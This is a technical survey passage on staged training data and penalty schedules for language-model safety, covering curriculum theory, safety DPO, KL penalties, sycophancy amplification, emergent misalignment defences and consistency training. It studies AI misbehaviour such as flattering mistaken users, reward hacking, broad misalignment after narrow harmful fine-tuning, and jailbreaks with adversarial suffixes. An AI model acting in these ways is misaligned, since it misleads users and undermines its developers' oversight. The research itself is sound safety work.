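*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) explains why the effect of order so often disappears, for a model simple enough to solve exactly. A fixed "teacher" network labels the data, and a "student" network learns from the labels. Each network has one layer and N inputs. In the main case, the teacher uses only half of the inputs, so the student has to learn which inputs are relevant and how to weight them.

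The irrelevant inputs determine difficulty. They have variance Δ, which is 0 in the easy examples and 1 in the hard ones, while the relevant inputs always have variance 1. The student's accuracy on new examples can be written as

A = ½ + (1/π) arcsin( c / √(1 + Δq) ).

c is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' weights on the relevant inputs, and q is the student's total squared weight on irrelevant inputs divided by its total squared weight on relevant ones. With c = 0.9, a student that ignores the irrelevant inputs is right 86% of the time. If it gives them as much total squared weight as the relevant ones (q = 1), its accuracy on hard examples falls to 72%.

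Saglietti and colleagues first studied a student model that sees each example once. Easy-first training made learning faster but barely improved final accuracy. Which order worked better depended on settings such as the size of the initial weights, and hard-first training beat easy-first when these were large.

They then let the student train on each stage until it converged, which is closer to ordinary practice. In the second stage, the student minimises a logistic loss on the hard examples plus a small L2 penalty. This function is convex and has exactly one minimum, so gradient descent reaches the same solution whatever the student learned in the first stage. The easy examples therefore have no effect on the final result, and the student would have done better to train on everything at once.

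To preserve the first stage, Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty that ties the new weights to the old ones. The second stage then minimises

L₂(W) + (γ₁₂/2) ‖W − W₁‖²,

where L₂ is the second-stage loss, W₁ is the solution from the first stage and γ₁₂ sets the strength of the tie. There is still only one minimum, but its position now depends on W₁.

A single weight on an irrelevant input shows how this works. In the easy stage that input is always zero, so the L2 penalty brings the weight to w₁ = 0. The hard examples contain chance correlations, and fitting them would move the weight to some other value, w₂. If the second-stage loss has curvature h in this direction, the tied minimum is at

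w = (h w₂ + γ₁₂ w₁) / (h + γ₁₂).

With γ₁₂ = 3h, the weight ends at a quarter of w₂. If the same happened to all the irrelevant weights in the example above and the relevant ones did not change, accuracy on hard examples would rise from 72% to 84%.

If the developer removes the tie and continues training, the formula predicts that the minimum returns to w₂ and that each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηh. At a learning rate of 0.01, half of the first stage's influence disappears in 69 steps if h = 1 but in about 69,000 steps if h = 0.001. A short test could therefore miss the loss of influence in directions that the new data barely constrain. In this model, a temporary tie only delays the move to w₂, so the tie must be permanent to have a lasting effect.

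A deep network has many minima, so the first stage of training could have a lasting effect even without a tie, as it does in the double well. But Saglietti and colleagues noted that experiments had shown no clear sign of this effect. They suggested that it may depend on careful choices of learning rate and training time.

The tie also has drawbacks. It helped most when the teacher used few inputs and the share of easy examples was close to the share of relevant inputs. With too few easy examples, the first stage could identify the relevant inputs but not estimate their weights well, and the tie then hindered the second stage. When more than half of the inputs were relevant, splitting the data into stages could do more harm than good.

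Saglietti and colleagues also tried the method on pairs of CIFAR-10 images placed side by side. A one-layer network had to classify the left image and ignore the right one, which had low contrast in the easy examples. The tied curriculum improved accuracy, especially when many examples were easy. In both tests the distracting inputs carried no information about the label, but a user's stated view does carry information about the answer. For sycophancy, the first stage would therefore need data in which that view does not predict the answer.

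### Staged data and staged penalties in a very small network

In 2025, researchers developing concept anchoring, which gives chosen concepts fixed places in a network's internal representation, tried staging both the data and the penalties (account updated in 2026). Their very small autoencoder compressed and reconstructed single colours, given as amounts of red, green and blue. Several regularisers encouraged it to arrange colours internally by hue, saturation and brightness.

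The curriculum began with the six primary and secondary colours, then added all other hues, and finally paler and darker shades. After the first stage, a penalty held the six colours in place, much like the tie in the teacher-student model. In about 25% of runs the colours ended up out of order, although only the random starting weights differed between runs. The disorder arose in the first stage, when the network had only six points from which to organise a 16-dimensional layer, and a penalty that preserves the result of that stage also preserves any mistakes in it.

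Training on all the colours from the start gave an orderly arrangement every time. The researchers also changed the regularisation, applying penalties to selected examples instead of in phases, so the order of the data may not explain the whole improvement. They argue that the network had formed a structure early in training that suited six colours and was hard to change later. This matches the critical periods that Achille and colleagues found with blurred images.

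Changing the penalty weights during training helped. The researchers searched for constant weights that would produce the same structure and did not find any. One reason may be that two of the penalties conflicted. One kept every representation at distance 1 from the origin, while the other pushed representations apart in straight lines, which changed that distance. With both active, the loss rose from about 1 to nearly 10,000. Reducing the second penalty to zero before fixing the six colours relieved the conflict. The researchers later redefined this penalty to depend only on the angles between representations, so it could stay on throughout training. A staged schedule may therefore help partly by compensating for conflicting penalties.

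Sudden steps in the weights caused brief jumps in the loss, but the final structures were almost the same as with smooth changes. The smooth schedule even gave a less regular arrangement midway through training. The similar final structures match the double-well result, where a sudden release worked as well as a gradual one if the intended minimum survived. However, the stepped schedule reduced the learning rate at each change and gave new colours a low weight at first, so the experiment does not show that steps without these precautions are safe. A network this small is also weak evidence of how language models would respond.

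### Ordering preference data by difficulty

Two studies from 2026 test data order on the safety of language models. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, worked with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. For a prompt x with a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] ),

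where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the unsafe response to the safe one, relative to the reference. The number β controls how strongly the reference holds the model back, much like the weight of a KL penalty.

Their method, Staged-Competence, has four steps:

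1. The untrained model answers every prompt. A small text encoder measures how similar its answer is to the safe response and to the unsafe one, and the difference is the score. A high score means that the model already answers safely, so the pair is easy.
2. The pairs are in order of difficulty, and each third of them forms one stage.
3. Within a stage, batches come only from the easiest fraction c(t) = √((1 − c₀²)t/T + c₀²) of its pairs, where t is the current step, T is the length of the stage and c₀ = 0.01. Half of the pairs are available after a quarter of the stage.
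4. At the end of each stage, the current model becomes the reference for the next.

Kumar and colleagues used three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training others had removed. Their data came from two public collections with 92,840 pairs, of which they kept only 10,931. In one collection, 82% of the responses labelled better were themselves unsafe, and in the other, 87% of the rejected responses were safe. They then compared the full method with three partial versions and with standard DPO. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over three training runs and three sets of prompts that differ from the training data.

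| Method | What differs from standard DPO | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | – | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Sequential | fixed order, easy to hard | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Curri-DPO | three stages, each with a new reference | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Sqrt-Competence | growing pool of pairs, one stage | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| Staged-Competence | growing pool, three stages, new references | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

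The full method reduced harmful responses by 13.6 percentage points. It also reduced the success rate of five kinds of jailbreak (attempts to get around a model's safety training) from 37.4% to 20.9%. Scores on general ability tests fell by up to about three points. The two main components contributed almost independently. The growing pool contributed 9 to 10 points with or without stages, and the stages with new references contributed about 4 points with or without the growing pool. Most of the growing pool's benefit came from Qwen3.

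Standard DPO ties the model throughout training to its starting point, which here is a model without safety training. Updating the reference instead ties each stage to the result of the previous one, as γ₁₂ does in the teacher-student theory. This may be important because each stage drops the earlier pairs, so the last stage contains only the hardest third. Strictly, dropping pairs breaks Bengio and colleagues' definition of a curriculum, in which no example's weight may fall.

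The growing pool changes how often each pair appears as well as the order. If batches come uniformly from the pool, a pair at relative difficulty d, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, appears about 2(1 − d) times as often as it would in ordinary training. In the version with a single stage, the hardest half of the data therefore supplies only a quarter of the training examples. Some of the gain could come from this emphasis on easy pairs, just as the best schedules for noisy images worked by leaving images out. A pool that grew in random order, like the control in the image experiments, would help show how much difficulty matters, but the comparison does not include one.

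The results suggest that data order can change which solution a model learns. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, all five methods scored within about three points of one another. On Qwen3, Curri-DPO was slightly more accurate than Staged-Competence (89.2% against 88.8%), but it gave harmful responses to 34.1% of the new prompts, compared with 13.3% for Staged-Competence. The safer models refused at most 1.1% of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, so they were not simply refusing anything that sounded dangerous.

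Faster learning could still explain the results. All the methods used the same number of training steps, apart from a shorter run for Yi. By the end of training, the gap between the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe responses was about 2.5 times as large under Staged-Competence as under standard DPO. Longer training or a smaller β might have produced a similar gap without a curriculum, but Kumar and colleagues kept these settings fixed.

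The size of the effect also varied by model. In single runs on Qwen3 models, the reduction in harmful responses grew from 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion. On a larger and noisier data set of 45,175 pairs, the rate of harmful responses fell from 58.5% to 23.2% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, but only from 72.2% to 65.6% for Llama 3.

These results don't show that the effect lasts, because training ended with the curriculum. The experiments also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Kumar and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning gives a model more capacity to overwrite what it learned from the curriculum. A direct test would be to continue training on shuffled pairs and check whether the methods converge.

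### When to add safety data during pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing at an earlier stage, before a model learns to follow instructions, and included some further training. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Three models trained only on text without harmful content until safety data were added after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. A fourth model never received safety data. These data included conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and harmful passages rewritten to explain the dangers.

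Some versions also learned a special tag that marked harmful text. The tag appeared with a probability of 5% at each position in a harmful passage. It enables SafeBeam, a method that generates several candidate continuations and drops those after which the model predicts the tag.

The best starting point depended on how the models generated text:

- With ordinary sampling, the safest pretrained models were those that started at 20% or 60%. The model without safety data was the least safe, although it had never seen harmful text either.
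- With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best. An early start also made it easier to separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activity.
- Against adversarial suffixes, strings of characters that a search algorithm finds to break a model's refusals, starts at 20% and 60% were more robust with SafeBeam. With ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference.

Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for one epoch on school mathematics problems, which contain no safety data. This is closer to a release than anything in the DPO study. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% were the safest afterwards, and those that started at 0% also did well. The models that started at 60% had looked equally good before fine-tuning, so some of their advantage may have been less durable. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% remained best.

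One possible reason waiting helps, according to Sam and colleagues, is that a model needs some general knowledge of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. Safety data might then become part of structures that later training does not easily change. *Lost but not erased* gives a similar explanation for early language learning, but the pretraining experiment doesn't test this mechanism.

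The models differed in the length of the phase with safety data as well as in when it began. That phase lasted 600 billion tokens with a start at 0%, 480 billion with a start at 20%, and 240 billion with a start at 60%. Quantity alone cannot explain the results, because more safety data did not consistently make a model safer. It could still hide part of the effect of timing, for instance by making the 60% start look worse than it would with an equal amount of safety data. The test was also short, at one epoch of mathematics. It shows that the timing of safety data can affect behaviour after the safety data stop, but not whether the difference would survive a long period of further training.

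## Penalty schedules in fine-tuning language models

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model in two steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers, and preference training then moves it towards answers that people rate highly. During preference training, they often add a KL penalty to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. Most experiments hold the penalty's weight constant, and only a few test a staged schedule.

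### The KL-penalised objective

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to give answers with a high predicted reward. For a prompt x, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, y is an answer drawn from it, r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the model's own answers, and β is the penalty weight. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that a large β leaves the model almost unchanged, while a very small one allows reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward.

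If training could set the probability of every answer freely, the optimum would be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. As β approaches zero, probability concentrates on the highest-reward answers that the reference model can produce, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

Suppose a mistaken user asks a question with two possible answers. The reference model gives the honest answer 80% of the time and the flattering one 20%, and the flattering answer scores 0.5 higher. The formula then multiplies the odds of flattery, initially 0.25, by exp(0.5/β).

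| β | Probability of the flattering answer |
|---|---|
| very large | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

The flattering answer becomes the more likely one once β falls below 0.36.

This idealised problem has only one optimum for each β, because the reward term is linear in the probabilities and the KL term is strictly convex. If β starts high and ends at 0.1, the model ends at 97% flattery, as it would have with β = 0.1 from the start. Lowering β over time with a fixed reference can therefore only delay this outcome. A real network might behave differently because its loss can have several minima.

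Even with the penalty removed completely, flattery can take a long time to become common if it starts out rare. In a model whose only parameter is the log-odds of flattery, gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.01 takes about 1,300 steps to raise flattery from 20% to 50%. Starting from 1%, it takes about 21,600 steps, because an answer the model rarely gives contributes little to the gradient. But a high β only holds the model near the reference, so an earlier stage of training would have to bring flattery down to 1%.

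### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

The reward gap in the example comes from the raters. Reward models are commonly trained on the assumption that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0.5 then means raters choose the flattering answer 62% of the time. At β = 0.1, training on this mild preference produces a model that flatters 97% of the time.

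Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case with any number of answers. (They write the penalty weight as 1/β; the formulas here keep β as the weight.) If the reference model agrees with a mistaken user with probability p, training at the optimum changes that probability by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) means that a model that almost never agrees with a false claim changes little.

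With a strong penalty, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. With a weak penalty, the few answers with the highest rewards can dominate and reverse the effect. For example, suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −0.2 and the other 1% score 2. Agreeing answers then have the lower average reward. At β = 1, training reduces the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 18%, but at β = 0.3 training raises it to 68%. The effect reverses at a β of about 0.6. A developer who gradually lowered β could therefore see sycophancy fall at first and conclude too early that the reward was safe.

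To measure how often agreeing responses get higher rewards than correcting ones, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong answer or an objection such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

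They then tested whether this gap predicts behaviour. A fine-tuned model produced several responses to each question, and the reward model picked the best. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on questions where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version before RLHF. So preference training can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the reward for each kind of question.

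The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the two-answer example, it is 0.5 at every β, equal to the reward gap. In the example with rare high-scoring answers, it is zero at β = 1 but 0.64 at β = 0.3, so a schedule that relaxes the KL penalty might have to strengthen the penalty on agreement at the same time. The remedy is theoretical, needs a reliable detector of agreement, and only keeps sycophancy at the reference model's level.

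An ordinary KL penalty limits how far a model moves but not in which direction, as Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pressure, What Pressure?*. Their method first fine-tunes a model on answers given without social pressure, then uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for resisting pressure and following evidence. It reduced one form of sycophancy by up to 17 points on a benchmark with kinds of pressure absent from training. The KL penalty's weight, β, stays at 0.2 throughout the reinforcement learning stage. Lower values made the model collapse into short, evasive answers.

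Most sycophancy may begin before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured three open models at successive stages and found that much of their sycophancy came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. On most benchmarks, preference training often added little or nothing. By contrast, Fel and colleagues studied a preference stage that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic.

Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Many tests count how often a model changes its answer after the user objects. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), this count combines the strength of the objection's effect with the model's initial confidence in its answer, and training after pretraining changes the initial confidence far more. For instance, an objection that lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 1 overturns an answer with 60%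 probability by reducing it to 36%, but does not overturn one with 90% probability, which it reduces to 77%.

If sycophancy comes mainly from the earlier stages, a penalty that starts in preference training is too late to prevent most of it. The KL penalty would even help preserve the sycophancy, because the reference model is already sycophantic.

### Schedules that vary the KL penalty

The oldest schedule in this field adjusts β automatically. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI set a target for the KL divergence and updated the weight by

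β(t+1) = β(t) (1 + 0.1 e(t)),

where e(t) is the relative distance from the target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the model has drifted too far, β rises by up to 2% per update. If it has moved too little, β falls. In the two-answer example, a target of about 0.1 nats would hold flattery near 40% however large the reward gap was. But the target covers all changes in behaviour, and training might use most of the allowance on flattery.

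In an early and influential test of KL penalties, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against an imitation, the true score, given by the large reward model, first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. A KL penalty increased the imitation's score at a given distance but gave no measurable improvement in the true score, and its effect was much like that of stopping training early. They tested constant penalties and warned that the result could depend on the training settings.

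Newer work has looked at resetting the reference. Training runs for a while with one reference model, then the current model becomes the new reference, and so on. If each round reaches its optimum, the model after k rounds is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(k r(x, y)/β).

Training for k rounds and resetting the reference after each one gives the same optimum as keeping the original reference and reducing the weight to β/k. In the example, two, five and ten rounds at β = 1 bring flattery to 40%, 75% and 97%, the same figures as in the table for β = 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Each reset therefore loosens the original constraint, even though β stays constant.

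*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two schedules. Reducing β to β/i in round i, with the original reference, worked notably better than a fixed β. Resetting the reference worked better still, even though the two schedules have the same optimum in theory. The paper suggests that a reset keeps the model near the region where the previous round found the reward model reliable, whereas a smaller β only weakens the penalty for moving away from the original reference. This is the clearest evidence that the timing of a KL penalty matters in RLHF, and it goes beyond the 2022 result. However, it concerns overall performance under an imperfect reward, which is a different problem from a reward that consistently favours flattery.

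Two other papers use resets for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), long training runs sometimes became unstable, with sudden drops in programming scores or jumps in KL divergence. Resetting the reference and the optimiser's internal state restored stability. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) simulates training for 10,000 steps with a reset every 100. The reward keeps improving, which helps only if the reward measures the right thing.

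Resets also make the optimum depend on earlier rewards, not just the current ones. Suppose the developer notices the raters' bias after five rounds and corrects it, so that both answers now earn the same reward. With the original reference, the optimum returns to 20% flattery, but with resets, the latest reference already flatters 75% of the time and the KL penalty keeps the model there.

The same memory can help the developer, as in the stages of Staged-Competence. If the reward favours honesty by 0.5 for ten rounds at β = 1, flattery falls from 20% to 0.2%. If the reward then favours flattery by the same amount, flattery returns to 20% after ten more rounds and reaches 97% after another ten. The rewards add up over the rounds, so the stage that rewards honesty delays sycophancy in proportion to its length.

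β can also vary between examples. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which concerns models of the kind that generate images, makes the penalty weaker for outputs with a low reward and stronger for those with a high one. Poor outputs can then change quickly, while good ones stay close to the original model. As rewards improve during training, the average penalty should rise. This is the opposite direction from *DRIVE*, where lowering the weight of a KL penalty worked better than raising it. The two methods train different kinds of model on different tasks, so the results do not directly conflict.

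A developer may not need to retrain a model to try a different β. Liu and colleagues prove that the optimal models for all values of β are mixtures of the reference model and any one trained model. They approximate such a mixture by combining the two models' scores for each next word:

μ h_trained + (1 − μ) h_ref,

which imitates training at β/μ. This makes it cheap to look for the point at which flattery takes over. But it reproduces only the optimum for each β, so it cannot reveal an effect that depends on the route taken during training.

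### Comparing defences with a constant penalty

In 2025, researchers compared seven ways of teaching a model a task without harmful side effects. In one of their two settings, which combined mathematics with sycophancy, they trained Gemma 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, to find greatest common divisors. Some examples were ordinary problems. In others, a user proposed a correct answer and the assistant confirmed it. None of the examples showed sycophancy, but "check the answer" and "agree with the user" fitted these confirmations equally well. After training, the model was better at mathematics but also more likely to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. The researchers counted only questions that the model could answer correctly when asked directly.

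As a remedy they had a small set of alignment data, in which the assistant corrects users who are wrong about capital cities. The best method used these data in a KL penalty:

L = L_task + β E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)],

where the average is over the alignment prompts. It gave a better balance between task performance and alignment than more complex methods, such as removing the part of each update that conflicts with the alignment data. Simply mixing the alignment data into training was not enough, because the model learned those examples without becoming less sycophantic in general. Giving them more weight helped but reduced performance on mathematics.

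No method avoided the trade-off with capability, and the results for sycophancy varied widely between runs. The choice of alignment data also mattered, since only corrections about divisors, and not examples from more distant subjects, prevented sycophancy on divisor questions.

The second setting was emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on other subjects. The KL penalty again gave the best balance. In both settings β was constant within each run, so the comparison does not test staged schedules.

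Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, ran a larger comparison with a company that offers fine-tuning to customers in mind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful datasets: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. They tested these defences:

- A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, calculated on the harmful training data themselves.
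- A feature-distance penalty on changes in the model's internal activity, with a weight of 1.
- Preventative steering, which adds a vector for an "evil" personality to the model's internal activity during training. The vector is the average difference in activity between answers given under an evil instruction and under a helpful one. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the harmful examples exert less pressure on the weights to produce it. The developer removes the vector after training.
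- An inoculation prompt, which has the same purpose but uses words. During training, the model's instructions tell it that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
- Interleaved data, which mixes in ordinary helpful answers amounting to 5% of the original data. An improved version selects answers that misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

The next table averages the published results over the four datasets, with one run per dataset. The middle column shows how well the model learned the harmful task. Higher is better in this test, because a good defence should block only the broader effects.

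| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training domain | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaved data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
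| Interleaved data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Selected data gave the best overall balance. The inoculation prompt worked better on a model with 32 billion parameters, where it reduced general misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5%.

The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment but also made the training task harder to learn. One likely reason is that it penalised change on the same examples that taught the task. In the 2025 comparison, the penalty applied only to separate alignment data and did not constrain training on the task.

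The KL penalty also reduced accuracy on harmless tasks, though not consistently. On algebra problems with the meanings of the operators swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy across three versions, while accuracy with the penalty stayed at or below 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored slightly higher with the penalty (44.6%) than without it (41.6%).

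The results also depended on the type of training. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91% without any defence and to 88% with the KL penalty. With preventative steering at the usual strength, accuracy fell to 38%.

The failure on swapped operators is a practical argument for a staged schedule, since a model might learn the new task if the penalty fell over time. Kaczér and colleagues varied the penalty's weight between runs, from 0.01 to 1, but kept it fixed within each run. They also cite evidence that misalignment spreads after only a little training without the penalty, and *BLOCK-EM* (2026) found that it eventually returned during longer training even with a constraint in force. Preventative steering and inoculation prompts include a kind of release, because the developer removes the vector or the prompt at the end. But training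 stops then too, so the tests cannot show whether the protection would last through further training.

### Learning-rate schedules and emergent misalignment

Li and colleagues showed in experiments with image patches that a learning-rate schedule can act as a staged regulariser. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a schedule could also prevent emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice for about 300 steps and looked for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better on other topics. Such a run would suggest a second minimum in which the harmful behaviour is confined to finance.

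*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* used 29 learning-rate schedules of two kinds. In one, the rate fell along a cosine curve, with restarts at a high rate in some runs. In the other, it rose and fell repeatedly. The researchers reported the largest difference in alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100, between two runs where the one with the better score also had the lower training loss.

The largest difference shrank as the number of questions grew. It was 16 to 17 points on the 24 questions that earlier studies had used, about 4 points on 200 general questions, and about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful topics. The first figure was therefore probably noise from a small test. Training loss remained a good guide to misalignment whatever the schedule. On the 320 questions, its correlation with the alignment score was 0.84, so runs that fitted the harmful data more closely were also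 more misaligned in general.

Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that are all misaligned. The experiment varied the learning rate over time but included no penalty on misaligned behaviour. Nothing in the training data distinguished bad advice in finance from bad behaviour everywhere, and a learning-rate schedule, like smoothing, does not add that information. The negative result therefore applies only to learning-rate schedules, tested on one model and one harmful dataset, and does not show what a staged penalty on the broader behaviour would do.

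### Consistency training

Consistency training targets sycophancy more directly. It teaches a model to answer a question the same way whether or not the user has stated a view. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two forms of it.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the model's answers:

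1. The model answers a "clean" question that contains no opinion from the user.
2. The researchers add a statement that the user favours a particular wrong answer.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give its original answer to the altered question.

Activation consistency training (ACT) penalises the squared distance between the model's internal activations on the altered question and the original model's activations on the clean one. The penalty applies to the text that the two prompts share at the end. A preliminary test suggested that this approach could work: copying the clean activations into a 2-billion-parameter model while it processed the altered question raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 49% to 86%.

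The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Before | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the unaltered questions never fell by more than 2.5 percentage points and often rose slightly. Each consistency loss had a constant weight, 1 for BCT and 0.0001 for ACT, and the models received no further training.

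Both methods use the original model as a reference, as a KL penalty does, but they take its behaviour from a different prompt. Suppose a model agrees with a user's wrong view 20% of the time, but gives the same wrong answer 5% of the time when the user states no view. A KL penalty keeps the rate near 20%, while consistency training pulls it towards 5%. This works only if the model behaves well on clean questions, such as those where the user states no view. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method can otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

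Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that consistency training can increase sycophancy. In 602 runs, they gave models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults, then applied one of seven consistency methods. These were BCT, ACT and five methods in which a model generates its own training answers, for instance by choosing the one it is most confident in or by revising a draft. To create sycophancy, they used problems about greatest common divisors in which the user was always right, the same design as in the 2025 comparison.

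Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of the 174 runs with that fault. On average, ACT raised sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0, though the BCT result was not statistically significant. Both methods greatly reduced other faults, such as reward hacking, which fell by 55.2 points with ACT and 48.5 with BCT.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens whatever a model does reliably. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while attempts at reward hacking varied widely between prompts. Choosing among candidate answers may also play a part, since sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 points) when the models trained on their own most likely answers with no selection.

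Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' findings to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary aligned models, whose answers to clean questions are usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani started with models that were already sycophantic, so the answers those models generated as training targets were often sycophantic too. This explanation fits methods that generate answers to a user's claim better than it fits BCT, whose clean questions contain no claim to agree with.

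A comparison between versions of Llama 3.1 suggests that the starting point matters. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions, which had only been pretrained, but had almost no effect (−0.2 points) in versions that had already had instruction and preference training. Africa and Mani therefore advise developers to reduce sycophancy before applying consistency training, although they did not test the same two treatments in both orders.

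## Which solution wins if training goes on

After release, only the training loss and any remaining regularisers act on the network, and given enough time they can move it from one solution to another. This also happens in runs without a staged schedule, where a network fits its data in one way for thousands of steps and then switches to another. In the small networks where researchers have studied such switches, the solution the network learns fastest comes first, and the one the full objective favours usually comes last.

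### Grokking and circuit efficiency

Grokking is a late switch from memorising to generalising. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered it in 2021 in networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Their networks soon got every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. After far more training, their accuracy on new examples rose to 100%.

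Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms. One memorises the training answers and the other computes the sum. Both can answer every training example correctly, but they differ in efficiency. A more efficient circuit needs smaller parameters to produce a given logit (the score a network gives an answer before converting scores into probabilities).

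Larger logits lower the training loss by making correct answers more confident, while weight decay shrinks the parameters that produce those logits. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and each circuit gives the right one a logit 10 higher than the rest. Either circuit then gives a training loss of 0.0051 nats. Suppose also that the squared parameters add up to 100 for the generalising circuit and 150 for the memorising one. With λ = 0.0001 and a weight decay penalty of λ/2 times this sum, the penalties are 0.0050 and 0.0075 respectively. Gradient descent can therefore still lower the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

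The switch comes late because the network learns the generalising circuit more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits, in which training adjusted only their strengths. Grokking appeared when the generalising circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. When they made it less efficient, it never took over. When they made both circuits equally quick to learn, test loss fell from the start.

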